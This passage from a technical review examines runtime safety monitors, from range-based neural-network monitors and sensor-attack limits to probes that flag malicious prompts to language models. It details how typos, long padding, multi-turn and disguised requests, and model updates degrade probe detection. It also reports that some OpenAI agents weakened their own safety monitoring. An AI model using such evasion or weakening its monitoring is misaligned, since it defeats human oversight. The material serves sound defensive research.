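| (3.4, 1) | 1.4 | 3.3 − 2 × 1.1 = 1.1 | 3.5 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.7 |

The plain monitor accepts values from 1.0 to 1.4, and the widened one accepts values from 0.7 to 1.7. If the input (3, 1) is altered slightly to (3.05, 1.1), the neuron's value is 0.85, so the plain monitor raises a false alarm and the widened one does not.

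In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats this calculation for each layer, using the previous layer's ranges as inputs. This is called interval bound propagation. The resulting ranges are never too narrow, but they can be much wider than necessary because the method ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons copy the same input, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The third neuron's value is always 0, but interval bound propagation gives it a range of −0.2 to 0.2. More precise methods take more computation.

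Cheng proved that if the monitor raises an alarm on an input, then every training input differs from that input by more than Δ in at least one value, where Δ is the size of change used to widen the ranges. The designer can measure these differences in the input itself or in the values of an earlier layer.

### Why the lemma does not cover missed errors

The lemma rules out false alarms on inputs that closely match the training data. It does not imply that the monitor will raise an alarm on an input far from the training data. In the example, the input (6, 2.2) is far from both training inputs, but it gives the neuron a value of 1.6. The plain monitor would have raised an alarm on this input, but the widened one accepts it. The input (10, 4.4) gives 1.2, which both monitors accept.

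The lemma even guarantees that the monitor will miss some errors. If an adversarial perturbation changes no pixel value by more than Δ and the original picture was in the training set, the monitor cannot raise an alarm on the altered version. A designer could address this by proving that the network's answer stays correct for every change up to Δ, but this would require a separate proof about the network.

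Widening has a similar effect on monitors that record only whether each neuron is above or below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 1.2, the range from 0.7 to 1.3 includes values on both sides, so the monitor has to accept either state of that neuron. If this happens to ten neurons for one training image, the monitor accepts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns because of that image alone.

Cheng tested the idea on a network that plots a path for a vehicle from camera images. The best plain monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images, and widening reduced this to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that is a change from one false alarm every 16 seconds to one every 80. Cheng also tested whether the monitors recognised darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, none of which were in the training data. The paper says the detection rate stayed "roughly the same" but gives no figures for it. Some monitors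 with no false alarms raised very few warnings, as one would expect if their ranges were too wide.

The test was preliminary, and a race track suits the method because the vehicle sees nearly the same views on every lap. On a public road, few images will match a training image to within a small Δ in every pixel, because moving the camera slightly sideways can change many pixel values a great deal. The lemma would still be true, but it would apply to few of the car's images. Box monitors can also miss errors as well as raise false alarms. Under noise, they caught as few as 6% of a runway detector's errors.

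A recent monitor for systems with random behaviour has the same kind of one-sided guarantee. It checks a quantity that should fall on average if the system's safety proof is valid. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proves a limit on the probability of a false alarm over the whole period of operation, not just at each check. The paper does not prove how well the monitor detects real violations, and leaves that to experiments.

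### Switching from a learned controller to a verified one

Runtime assurance aims to rule out accidents rather than false alarms. A monitor switches from a learned controller to a simpler fallback when the system comes too close to danger. Engineers verify the fallback and the switching rule, so they don't have to prove that the learned controller is safe.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle and the fallback needs 50 metres to stop it. The traditional proof first shows that the monitor switches to the fallback before the distance falls below 50 metres, and then that the fallback always stops the vehicle in time.

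The first step assumes that the monitor knows the true distance. *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (Kaczmarek, 2026) replaces this assumption with measured error rates. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor that makes random errors. An engineer measures how often it misses a danger, how often it raises a false alarm and how its detection delay varies. These measurements give an upper limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

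A simplified calculation (not Kaczmarek's own formula) shows how such a limit works. Suppose a vehicle meets 20 dangerous situations in a year. The monitor misses 1% of them and detects another 0.5% too late. The probability of at least one failure during the year is at most

20 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.30

This holds even if the failures are not independent. The limit would fall to 1% only if missed and late detections together fell to 0.05%.

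The weak point is that the rates come from past conditions. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this weakness in the formula. Its monitor learns its threshold from n recorded examples of faults, and the probability of missing a new fault is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

δ is the designer's chosen miss rate. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. It runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. With δ = 0.05, 99 examples and unchanged conditions, the limit is 0.06. If a fifth of the faults during use occur in a kind of fog absent from the recordings, and the rest follow the old pattern, TV is 0.2 and the limit rises to 0.26. The formula gives only a worst case, so the monitor may do much better than that in fog.

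### When safe and unsafe situations give the same readings

An error with a known maximum size is easier to handle because the designer can add a safety margin, as with the glucose alarm. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 10 metres, a monitor that switches at any reading of 60 metres or less always switches in time, but it may switch needlessly at a true distance of up to 70 metres.

No other rule can avoid this trade-off with the same sensor. A reading of 55 metres could come from a vehicle at 45 metres, which has to switch, or from one at 65 metres, which does not, and any rule must treat the two alike. In general, if the error can be as large as e, the threshold has to be 50 + e, and needless switches can occur up to a true distance of 50 + 2e.

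Delay increases the safety margin a monitor needs, as with Tesla's warnings. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) makes a similar point about how often the monitor checks. In its example, a monitor can misjudge the risk twice in a row at the lowest risk level without a safe-distance rule being broken, but only once at the middle level and never at the highest. A monitor that checks too rarely may detect a rise in risk only after the vehicle has skipped a level.

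Now suppose that an attacker can make the sensor report any distance. If the vehicle is at 45 metres and the sensor reports 200, a threshold of 60 fails, and so does every other threshold below 200. The attacker can exceed any threshold the designer picks, so the only safe rule is never to let the learned controller drive. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a neural network whose monitor rejects every input is likewise safe but performs badly.

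Extra sensors help if the attacker controls only some of them. With two distance sensors, readings of 45 and 65 could mean that the vehicle is at 45 metres and the second reading is false, or that it is at 65 metres and the first is false. With three sensors and at most one false reading, readings of 45, 45 and 65 mean that the vehicle is at 45 metres.

Al-Eryani proved a general version of this for systems that change over time. Suppose an attacker controls up to q measurement channels. A monitor that overrides the learned controller only when the system really approaches danger can guarantee safety only if the system's state can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. The number is 2q because an attacker who falsifies q channels can make q honest ones look like the false ones. If the condition fails, the attacker can produce two sequences of events with identical readings,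 one that stays safe and one that becomes dangerous. The monitor cannot tell them apart, even with more computing power, a better model or less noise.

The attacker needs a way to steer the system into the hidden danger, and the proof assumes that the learned controller is compromised and can do this. In some of the simulated systems, the controller had too few ways to act, so the attack was impossible even though the readings were ambiguous.

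### An attack on a simulated mobile network

Al-Eryani tried the attack on a simulated mobile phone network in which a learned controller shares the load among six cells. Six measurements came from handsets, which an attacker could own, and two came from counters inside the base station. This network could tolerate one false channel, but the attacker controlled two. The table gives the largest deviation from the target load, where a value above 1 is an overload.

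| How the monitor treats ambiguous readings | Largest deviation | Switched at step |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one possible state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses a least-squares estimate | 0.77 | 14 |
| Switches as soon as the possible states disagree | 0.23 | 5 |
| Switches when any possible state is near the limit | 0.58 | 13 |
| The same, without correcting for its own delay | 18.5 | 18 |

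The first monitor's estimate was 65 times too low when the network became overloaded. The least-squares monitor, which Al-Eryani calls current practice, correctly switched at step 14 in this run. But the readings would have been exactly the same in the harmless version of events, so it would have switched at step 14 there too.

The fourth monitor applies the same idea as switching at a reading of 60. It considers every state that fits the readings and acts on the worst one, so it cannot miss a danger as long as the true state is among those it considers. This costs unnecessary switches, and an attacker who drives the system near its limit can force one at will. When noise has a maximum size v, the possible values of the safety-relevant quantity can differ by up to

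D = 2v/γ

where γ measures how strongly the readings respond to that quantity after removing the worst 2q channels. In the distance example, v is 10 and γ is 1, so D is 20 metres. That is the gap between 50 metres, where the vehicle has to switch, and 70, beyond which it never switches needlessly. As γ approaches zero the gap grows without limit, and the fallback ends up in permanent control.

Two design changes made the simulated network more tolerant of false channels. The monitor only needs to determine whether the system is near the danger limit, not its full state. Applying that limit to the total load instead of to every cell let the network tolerate three false channels instead of one. Adding three trusted counters inside the base station had a larger effect. Their readings determined the state by themselves, so all six handset channels could be false at once. These numbers come from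 one small network, but other monitors should also be able to ignore untrusted sensors if they have enough trustworthy ones of their own.

The same theory suggests that monitors will work poorly if they judge a group of learned controllers only by whether their messages agree. Al-Eryani built one that scored each controller's trustworthiness from 0 to 1. It lowered the score of a controller that was simply wrong from 1.00 to 0.02. During the attack, however, every controller correctly reported what the false readings implied, and no score fell below 0.48 even as the network became badly overloaded.

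Random noise seldom makes two situations look exactly alike. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a limit for situations that the readings partly distinguish. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, and the total variation distance between their readings is at most δ. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of allowing the action when it is dangerous, and β the probability of blocking it when it is safe. Then

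α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the designer accepts a risk of 0.01, the monitor has to block the safe action at least 89% of the time. Only readings that separate the two situations better can lower this minimum.

### Controllers that keep proposing actions

A learned planner may propose several actions and carry out the first one that the monitor accepts. Wan and colleagues show that this can undo a guarantee about single actions. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions, and its errors on different actions are independent. If the planner submits ten dangerous actions in turn, the probability that the monitor accepts at least one is

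1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

After 50 attempts it is 0.92. The planner need not intend any harm, since trying again after a rejection is enough.

The proposed solution is for the monitor to fix the complete set of allowed actions before it considers any proposal. The guarantee then concerns the probability that this set contains a dangerous action, so the number of attempts no longer matters. Over multiple steps, the probability of an accident is at most the sum of these probabilities at each step, plus the probability that the design's safety proof fails.

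Unlike the coverage of the lidar braking monitor, this limit stays the same if engineers retrain or replace the controller. But it requires the set of allowed actions to be right whatever the controller does, which is very demanding. At ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, keeping the hourly limit at 1% means the probability of a wrong set at each step must average less than about 3 in 10 million, even before allowing for flaws in the design proof.

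### Learned models that overestimate risk

These switching rules need a model of how the system behaves. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn one from simulated runs. In one of their examples, an aircraft is about to land while vehicles move near the runway. The monitor receives only noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions and must calculate the probability of a collision in the next few steps.

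One monitor with a mathematical guarantee uses a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities and the monitor receives only noisy signs of the current state. This version of the model gives each probability as a range instead of a single number. The monitor reports the highest risk that is consistent with both the ranges and the readings so far.

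Suppose a vehicle is waiting beside the runway and, judging from the data, enters it at each step with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Over two steps, the risk is between 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If the threshold is 0.4, the monitor raises an alarm because the upper bound exceeds it. A monitor that used a single estimate of 0.2 would calculate a risk of 0.36 and raise no alarm. If the true probability is 0.25, the risk is about 0.44, which is above the threshold.

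Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor, which knows the true probabilities but sees the same noisy readings. They proved that their monitor is cautious if every true probability lies within the range the monitor assigns to it, and that these ranges converge to the true values as the amount of data grows without limit, provided the designer has listed the right states.

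Those two proofs leave a gap, because with limited data a range can miss the true value. Each range starts wide and narrows as data come in. Suppose a range starts at 0.1 to 0.9 and the method gives this starting range the same weight as ten observations. The vehicle then enters the runway on 27 of 90 occasions. The updated range is

(10 × 0.1 + 27)/100 = 0.28 to (10 × 0.9 + 27)/100 = 0.36

If the true probability is 0.25, seeing 27 entries in 90 would not be unusual, but the range would exclude the true value and the monitor might underestimate the risk.

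This seems to have been uncommon in the experiments. The researchers compared their monitor, which used ranges, with one that used single estimates, on simulated landings, a robot avoiding another robot, and a board game. In one robot test, the single-estimate monitor underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, though usually only slightly, while the monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference was larger in a test with states that rarely occurred. With few examples of those states, the single-estimate monitor sometimes rated a high risk as low, while the other monitor's ranges stayed wide and its estimates stayed high.

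The results were weaker when the assumptions failed or the system was large. In a version of the board game that hid some of the system's variables from the learner, the monitor missed more dangers than the ideal one at some thresholds. In a landing simulation with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal. A version with 21,520 states did not finish within the 12-hour limit. A camera's view of a real airport would be much harder to reduce to a list of states.

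Even a cautious monitor can miss a danger, because the ideal monitor averages the risk over every state that could have produced the readings. Suppose certain readings are followed by a collision one time in ten and are otherwise harmless. The ideal monitor reports a risk of 0.1 and a cautious one might report 0.15, so neither would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.4. A monitor that acts on the worst possible state would raise an alarm every time, and nine out of ten alarms would be false.

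### Checking the assumptions in use

Engineers could test many of these assumptions against records of the system in operation. The papers mostly don't provide such tests, so the checks in the table are suggestions.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng's lemma | New inputs lie within Δ of a training input | Measure the share of recorded images that do |
| Cheng's lemma | The network has not changed | Recalculate the ranges after every update |
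| Kaczmarek's bound | Error rates and delays are as measured | Label a random sample of recorded episodes and compare timestamps |
| Al-Eryani's condition | At most q channels are false and noise is limited | Compare the readings with trusted sensors |
| Al-Eryani's condition | The fallback can always recover after a switch | Test it under the heaviest expected load |
| Wan and colleagues' limit | Every command passes through the monitor | Compare the commands carried out with those allowed |
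| Skurka and colleagues' proof | The states are complete and the ranges correct | Compare how often each change of state occurs with its range |

The check on the fallback matters even when every reading is accurate. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, an attacker used real devices to add real traffic. The system handled two extra sessions per period but became overloaded with five. The monitor detected the problem and correctly switched to the fallback, but the fallback could not shed load fast enough.

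Miss rates are harder to check than false-alarm rates because a missed danger produces no alarm to review. The random sample therefore has to include episodes in which the monitor raised no alarm, and engineers need another source of evidence about what happened in them. The Markov model is hard to check for the same reason, since its true states are hidden during operation. Engineers would need something like the ground vehicles' own position records to find out afterwards which states occurred.

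Engineers can partly check for changed conditions by training a classifier to tell old data from new. With equal amounts of each, the best possible classifier is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If a classifier is right on 60% of a large set of fresh examples, TV is at least about 0.2. Accuracy near 50% doesn't show that the distributions are the same, because a better classifier might find a difference. To apply this check to the bound on missed faults, engineers need new examples of faults, which should be rare.

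Comparing two sensors can reveal an error larger than the design allows. If each is supposed to be within 10 metres of the truth and their readings differ by more than 20 metres, at least one has exceeded its limit. But the sensors can also agree when both are wrong. And if an attacker makes the readings in a dangerous situation identical to those in a safe one, no test of those readings can distinguish the two situations.

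The attacker needs an accurate model of the system to make the match exact, which gives the defender some protection but no guarantee. In Al-Eryani's simulations, attacks left detectable traces in 92% of attempts when the attacker's model was off by 1%, and in 76% when it was off by 0.5%.

Small errors in the defender's model can also inflate the number of false channels a network appears to tolerate. The simulated network could tolerate one, but when Al-Eryani estimated its model from the network's own data, with an error of about 0.14%, the standard test gave three. The test checks only whether the remaining channels respond to a change at all, and the model errors made it look as if they did when they did not. Requiring γ to be at least 0.001 restored the correct answer. An engineer who relies on such a result should therefore state the smallest γ that counts and choose it to suit the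 noise in the real sensors.

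## Probes that monitor language models

The guarantees in the previous section depend on engineers being able to define the danger precisely, as they can with a collision or an overload. Nobody has defined malicious requests to a language model as precisely, so monitors for these models usually learn from examples. Many of these monitors are probes, the small classifiers that Duan tested on updated models.

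### How a probe scores a message

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers it computes a list of activations for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe takes one such list x, multiplies each number by a learned weight w, and adds the results to a constant b:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and b = −0.5. The score s is 1 − 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts it to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers find the weights by training the probe on messages already labelled malicious or harmless.

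Probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. The main alternative is to have a second language model read every message. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. The probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models they compared it with.

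Nearly all messages to a popular service are harmless, so a probe needs a very low false-alarm rate. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

### Detection after a few typing errors

In *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and LeVi of the security firm Zenity trained a linear probe to recognise malicious prompts, such as requests for phishing emails or text telling the model to ignore its instructions. They used 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. The probe read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of each message.

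They then added ordinary typing errors to the test prompts, changing 3.3 characters per message on average. The errors included a neighbouring-key typo in the last word, another typo earlier in the message, a misplaced capital and a wrong or missing final punctuation mark.

| | Original prompts | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |
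| Detection at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |

With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. The AUC barely moved because it averages over every pairing of a malicious prompt with a harmless one. Suppose a malicious prompt scores higher than 99.9% of harmless prompts, and a typo lowers its score to above only 98% of them. Its contribution to the AUC falls only from 0.999 to 0.98, but the probe now misses it because its score is below the threshold. If this happens to 12% of malicious prompts, detection falls by 12 percentage points and the AUC by only about 0.002.

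The published figures fit this explanation. When malicious prompts contained typing errors, 11.3% of them scored above the 5% threshold but below the 1% threshold, compared with 2.1% when they did not. The errors lowered the average score of malicious prompts by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and hardly changed the median, but they lowered the scores of the worst-affected 5% by at least 0.49.

David and colleagues chose the threshold separately for the misspelled prompts, so that 1% of the harmless ones still triggered an alarm. Adjusting the threshold therefore can't restore the lost detection rate without causing more false alarms.

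They do not claim this combination of errors is typical of real users. But an attacker could add the errors on purpose without access to the model, and the model would usually still understand the request. An AI judge compared responses to original and misspelled prompts, some with much heavier misspelling, and found that the models had understood the same intent in 94.6% of cases.

### Why reading a few tokens later helps

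In the three models tested, a typo turned the activation vector at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average, with little change in length. For comparison, the last-token vectors of two different prompts typically differed by about 35° in Llama.

Suppose a probe scores a vector of activations by how far it points in one direction. A vector of length 10 at 20° to that direction scores 10 × cos 20° ≈ 9.4. If a typo turns the vector another 50° away, the score falls to 10 × cos 70° ≈ 3.4. With thousands of activations, the vector can also turn in ways that hardly affect the score, which may be why most prompts' scores barely changed.

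The effect of a typo fades quickly. Ten tokens later, the change in direction was less than 15% of its size at the typo. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore most sensitive to errors at the end of a message. A more complex classifier reading the same token lost 12.5 points, about as many as the linear probe, so the problem was where the probe read the activations.

The repair adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activations at the end of that text. The system discards the extra tokens before the model writes its reply. After retraining at the new position, the probe detected 99.3% of the original malicious prompts and 98.7% of the misspelled ones. The original probe, when trained on misspelled text, detected only 93.8% of the misspelled prompts. The extra tokens added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135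 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

A probe can also combine activations from many tokens. The table shows how many percentage points each design's detection rate fell, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column shows the drop in a harsher test, with a typo in every second word.

| What the probe uses | Errors mostly near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
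| Average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned importance | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging reduces the effect of a few errors but not of errors spread through the whole message. The last two designs can give more weight to the tokens that still carry a clear signal, and they are the safest choices if the designer doesn't know where errors will occur.

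### Text from an unfamiliar source

In all those results, the training and test prompts came from the same 29 datasets. David and colleagues also trained each probe on 28 datasets and tested it on the one left out. Without typos, the average AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the last-token probe detected only 39% of malicious prompts on average across the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts. The added text raised this to 47%, but typing errors then lowered detection by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 without the added text. So the added text made the probe somewhat better on unfamiliar sources, but did not make it less sensitive to typos there.

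The failures varied greatly between sources. At a threshold of 0.5, all five designs wrongly flagged more than 97% of the prompts in one dataset of harmless conversations about using software tools. The paper's explanation is that the probes learn a mixture of malicious intent and surface features of particular datasets. Those features change with a new source, which can mislead a probe much as a new setting can mislead a detector of unfamiliar images. This is probably a bigger problem than typos for a company whose users write differently from the training data.

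### Other probes with a high AUC and weak detection

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found the same gap in other tasks. One monitor identified high-stakes requests, and another predicted whether a model would refuse to answer. Both combined a probe with evidence from the text. Gao set the thresholds on separate data so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate would not exceed 5% or 10%.

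| | High-stakes requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.957 | 0.935 |
| Detection, limit of 5% | 64% | 72% |
| Detection, limit of 10% | 74% | 78% |

Part of the shortfall arose because the thresholds were stricter than the 5% limit on false alarms required. The actual false-alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.4%, so looser thresholds would have detected more. Gao tried a looser threshold for refusals, but detection rose only from 72% to about 75%.

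In a third test, an AI agent read a document or message containing a planted instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow it. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once.

Each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. As with the planner that keeps proposing actions, more attempts make at least one mistake more likely. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% per case therefore required a much higher threshold, which none of the unsafe attempts reached. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it is calculated on single attempts. The test was small, and a system that makes only one attempt could use a lower threshold.

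Two other monitors in the same test had false alarm rates of 19% and 20%, although their thresholds were meant to keep the rate below 10%. Gao concluded that the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

In a fourth test, Gao could not set a threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless cases. It takes at least 59 to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, because a monitor with a true rate of 5% would have a 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 5% chance of raising no alarm on any of the 59.

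### A fixed threshold after a model update

David and colleagues reset the threshold in their test, and detection still fell. A probe can also fail when it still ranks prompts well but its old threshold no longer suits the scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 updates to public language models. They set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm, then updated the model and left the probe and threshold unchanged.

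In 10 of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled. In the worst case, replacing Mistral-7B's base version with the version trained to follow instructions raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, because the update raised scores in general.

Updating Mistral-7B from one instruction-following version to the next had the opposite effect. Detection fell from 74% to 37% and false alarms became about 18 times rarer, but the AUC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who saw fewer false alarms might not realise that the probe was now missing most malicious prompts.

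Most of the large changes came from replacing a base model with its instruction-following version, a bigger step than many routine updates. Nine updates were to models already in use as assistants or in the later stages of training, and only three of these changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of two or more. Some of these updates also changed the standard text that surrounds a user's message, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

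The false-alarm rate is easy to restore without new labels. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine tests where they tried it. But resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. In the worst case above, detection was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

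Duan had warned that nobody can detect this kind of damage without measuring the probe again. Shire and Kim's results suggest that engineers also have to measure it at the threshold in use. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, a check based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had changed by at least a factor of two. A check that estimated the new rate from the average and spread of the scores for harmless prompts flagged 92% of those cases and passed 90% of the undamaged ones.

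### Long and multi-turn inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was handling long inputs. Training on them would have cost about 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers trained most of their probes without long inputs. They then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, with an attack request placed before, within or after a large amount of computer code.

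A probe that averages its scores over all tokens fails to detect an attack request surrounded by enough ordinary text. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack request score 5 each and 100 ordinary tokens score −1 each. The average is 2. Adding 900,000 more ordinary tokens lowers the average to almost −1.

Taking the highest score instead avoids the dilution, but it gives a long harmless input hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high score by accident. One such probe flagged 1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones at the same threshold. As a compromise, the selected design computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

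In the table, disguised attacks are requests that another model rewrote as part of a story. All figures except those in the last column are shares of attacks missed.

| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Disguised attacks | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average of all tokens | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% | 0% |
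| Highest token scores | 15% | 0.4% | 31% | 45% | 7.8% |
| Selected design | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 29% | 36% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.7% |

The selected design cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 3%, though it added some false alarms. It did almost as well as the probe trained on long inputs. A system called AlphaEvolve, which automatically searched through about 2,500 designs, also arrived at probes that use the highest scores.

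Multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation begins innocently and becomes malicious over several messages, remained hard to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. Another version missed only 3%, but it flagged 70% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. Disguised attacks were even harder to detect. The authors say that their techniques do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

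The threshold depends partly on a judgment about which mistakes are worse. When setting it, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. A provider more concerned about missed attacks would choose a lower threshold and wrongly flag more users' ordinary prompts.

A probe can classify the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed about 8% of messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone. The combination could also do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large, so the exact ranking of methods could change with other test data.

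### Where probes have proved robust

Probes are robust to some changes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested the small rounding differences that arise when a computer processes a different number of requests together or stores numbers with less precision. For the same input text, these differences changed only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts (about one in 1,300).

Verdicts changed more often when probes read text the model was writing. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, mostly because rounding had led the model to generate different words. Where the recorded tokens matched, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed.

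Khatri used probes for film-review sentiment and spam, with test sets of about 1,000 examples or fewer. Safety probes often have to separate more similar messages at a stricter threshold, so they may be more sensitive. In these tests, however, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate changed by at most 0.34 points, far less than the 12-point loss from typos.

There is also some evidence that engineers can reuse a probe on a different model. They can't reuse a standard probe this way, because the same activation can have unrelated meanings in two models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replaced the probe's raw activations with the angles between a new message's activations and those of each of a fixed set of examples, called anchors.

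Suppose the anchors are a recipe, a phishing request and a poem. A new message might be at angles of 70°, 25° and 80° to them in one model and 68°, 30° and 77° in another. The raw activations could be completely different, but the message is closest to the phishing request in both models, so the same probe can work.

When moved to another model, these anchored probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the margin by which their AUC exceeded the chance level of 0.5. At 85%, an AUC of 0.90 would fall to 0.84. In one test of detecting unsafe responses, the AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, and in another from 0.875 to 0.836. Anchored probes also withstood fine-tuning better than standard ones.

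Transfer failed for some models. The transferred probes for unsafe responses had AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.67 on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI. A transferred probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.52, while one trained directly on GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.79, so the model contained information that the transferred probe failed to detect. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they measured detection at a 10% false-alarm rate, so the 85% figure probably overstates how well a transferred probe would work as an alarm.

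### Language models as monitors

A language model can review both a user's requests and an AI agent's actions. OpenAI has built a monitor that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. Reviewing the whole sequence could reveal a problem that no single action shows, but it also gives the monitor much more text to review. Language models used as monitors miss dangerous actions more often in long transcripts than in short ones.

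Outsiders often can't tell how well a company's monitoring works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in October 2026 that unpublished examples had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An agent may also interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI reported the same month that in two cases its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

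## What evidence would justify relying on a monitor

Before relying on a monitor, an engineer or regulator needs evidence that it will catch enough of the model's errors in service. An average score is not enough, because conditions such as fog can make both the model and the monitor worse at the same time. A good result from a test with too few hazards is also weak evidence.

### Fog that affects both the model and the monitor

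A hypothetical camera system operates in clear weather 99% of the time and in fog 1%. In clear weather, the model is wrong on 0.1% of inputs and the monitor catches 99% of those errors. In fog, the model is wrong on 10% of inputs and the monitor catches only 10% of those errors. The table gives the expected counts for a million inputs.

| | Inputs | Model errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
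| Clear weather | 990,000 | 990 | 980 | 10 |
| Fog | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,990 | 1,080 | 910 |

Testing in clear weather would give an estimate of 10 undetected errors per million inputs. The true rate is about 910 per million, and 99% of those errors occur in fog.

Even a test that includes fog will overstate the monitor's coverage if engineers weight the results by the time spent in each condition. They would calculate coverage of 0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 98%. The monitor actually catches 1,080 of 1,990 errors, or about 54%, because about half of the model's errors occur in fog, where the monitor catches only 10% of them.

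Testing the model and the monitor separately can lead to the same mistake. Averaged over time, the model's error rate is 0.199% and the monitor's miss rate is 1.89%. Multiplying the two gives 38 undetected errors per million inputs, which is 24 times too low. The correct formula has another term:

undetected error rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together across conditions. It would be zero if fog affected only the model or only the monitor. Here it accounts for 872 of the 910 undetected errors.

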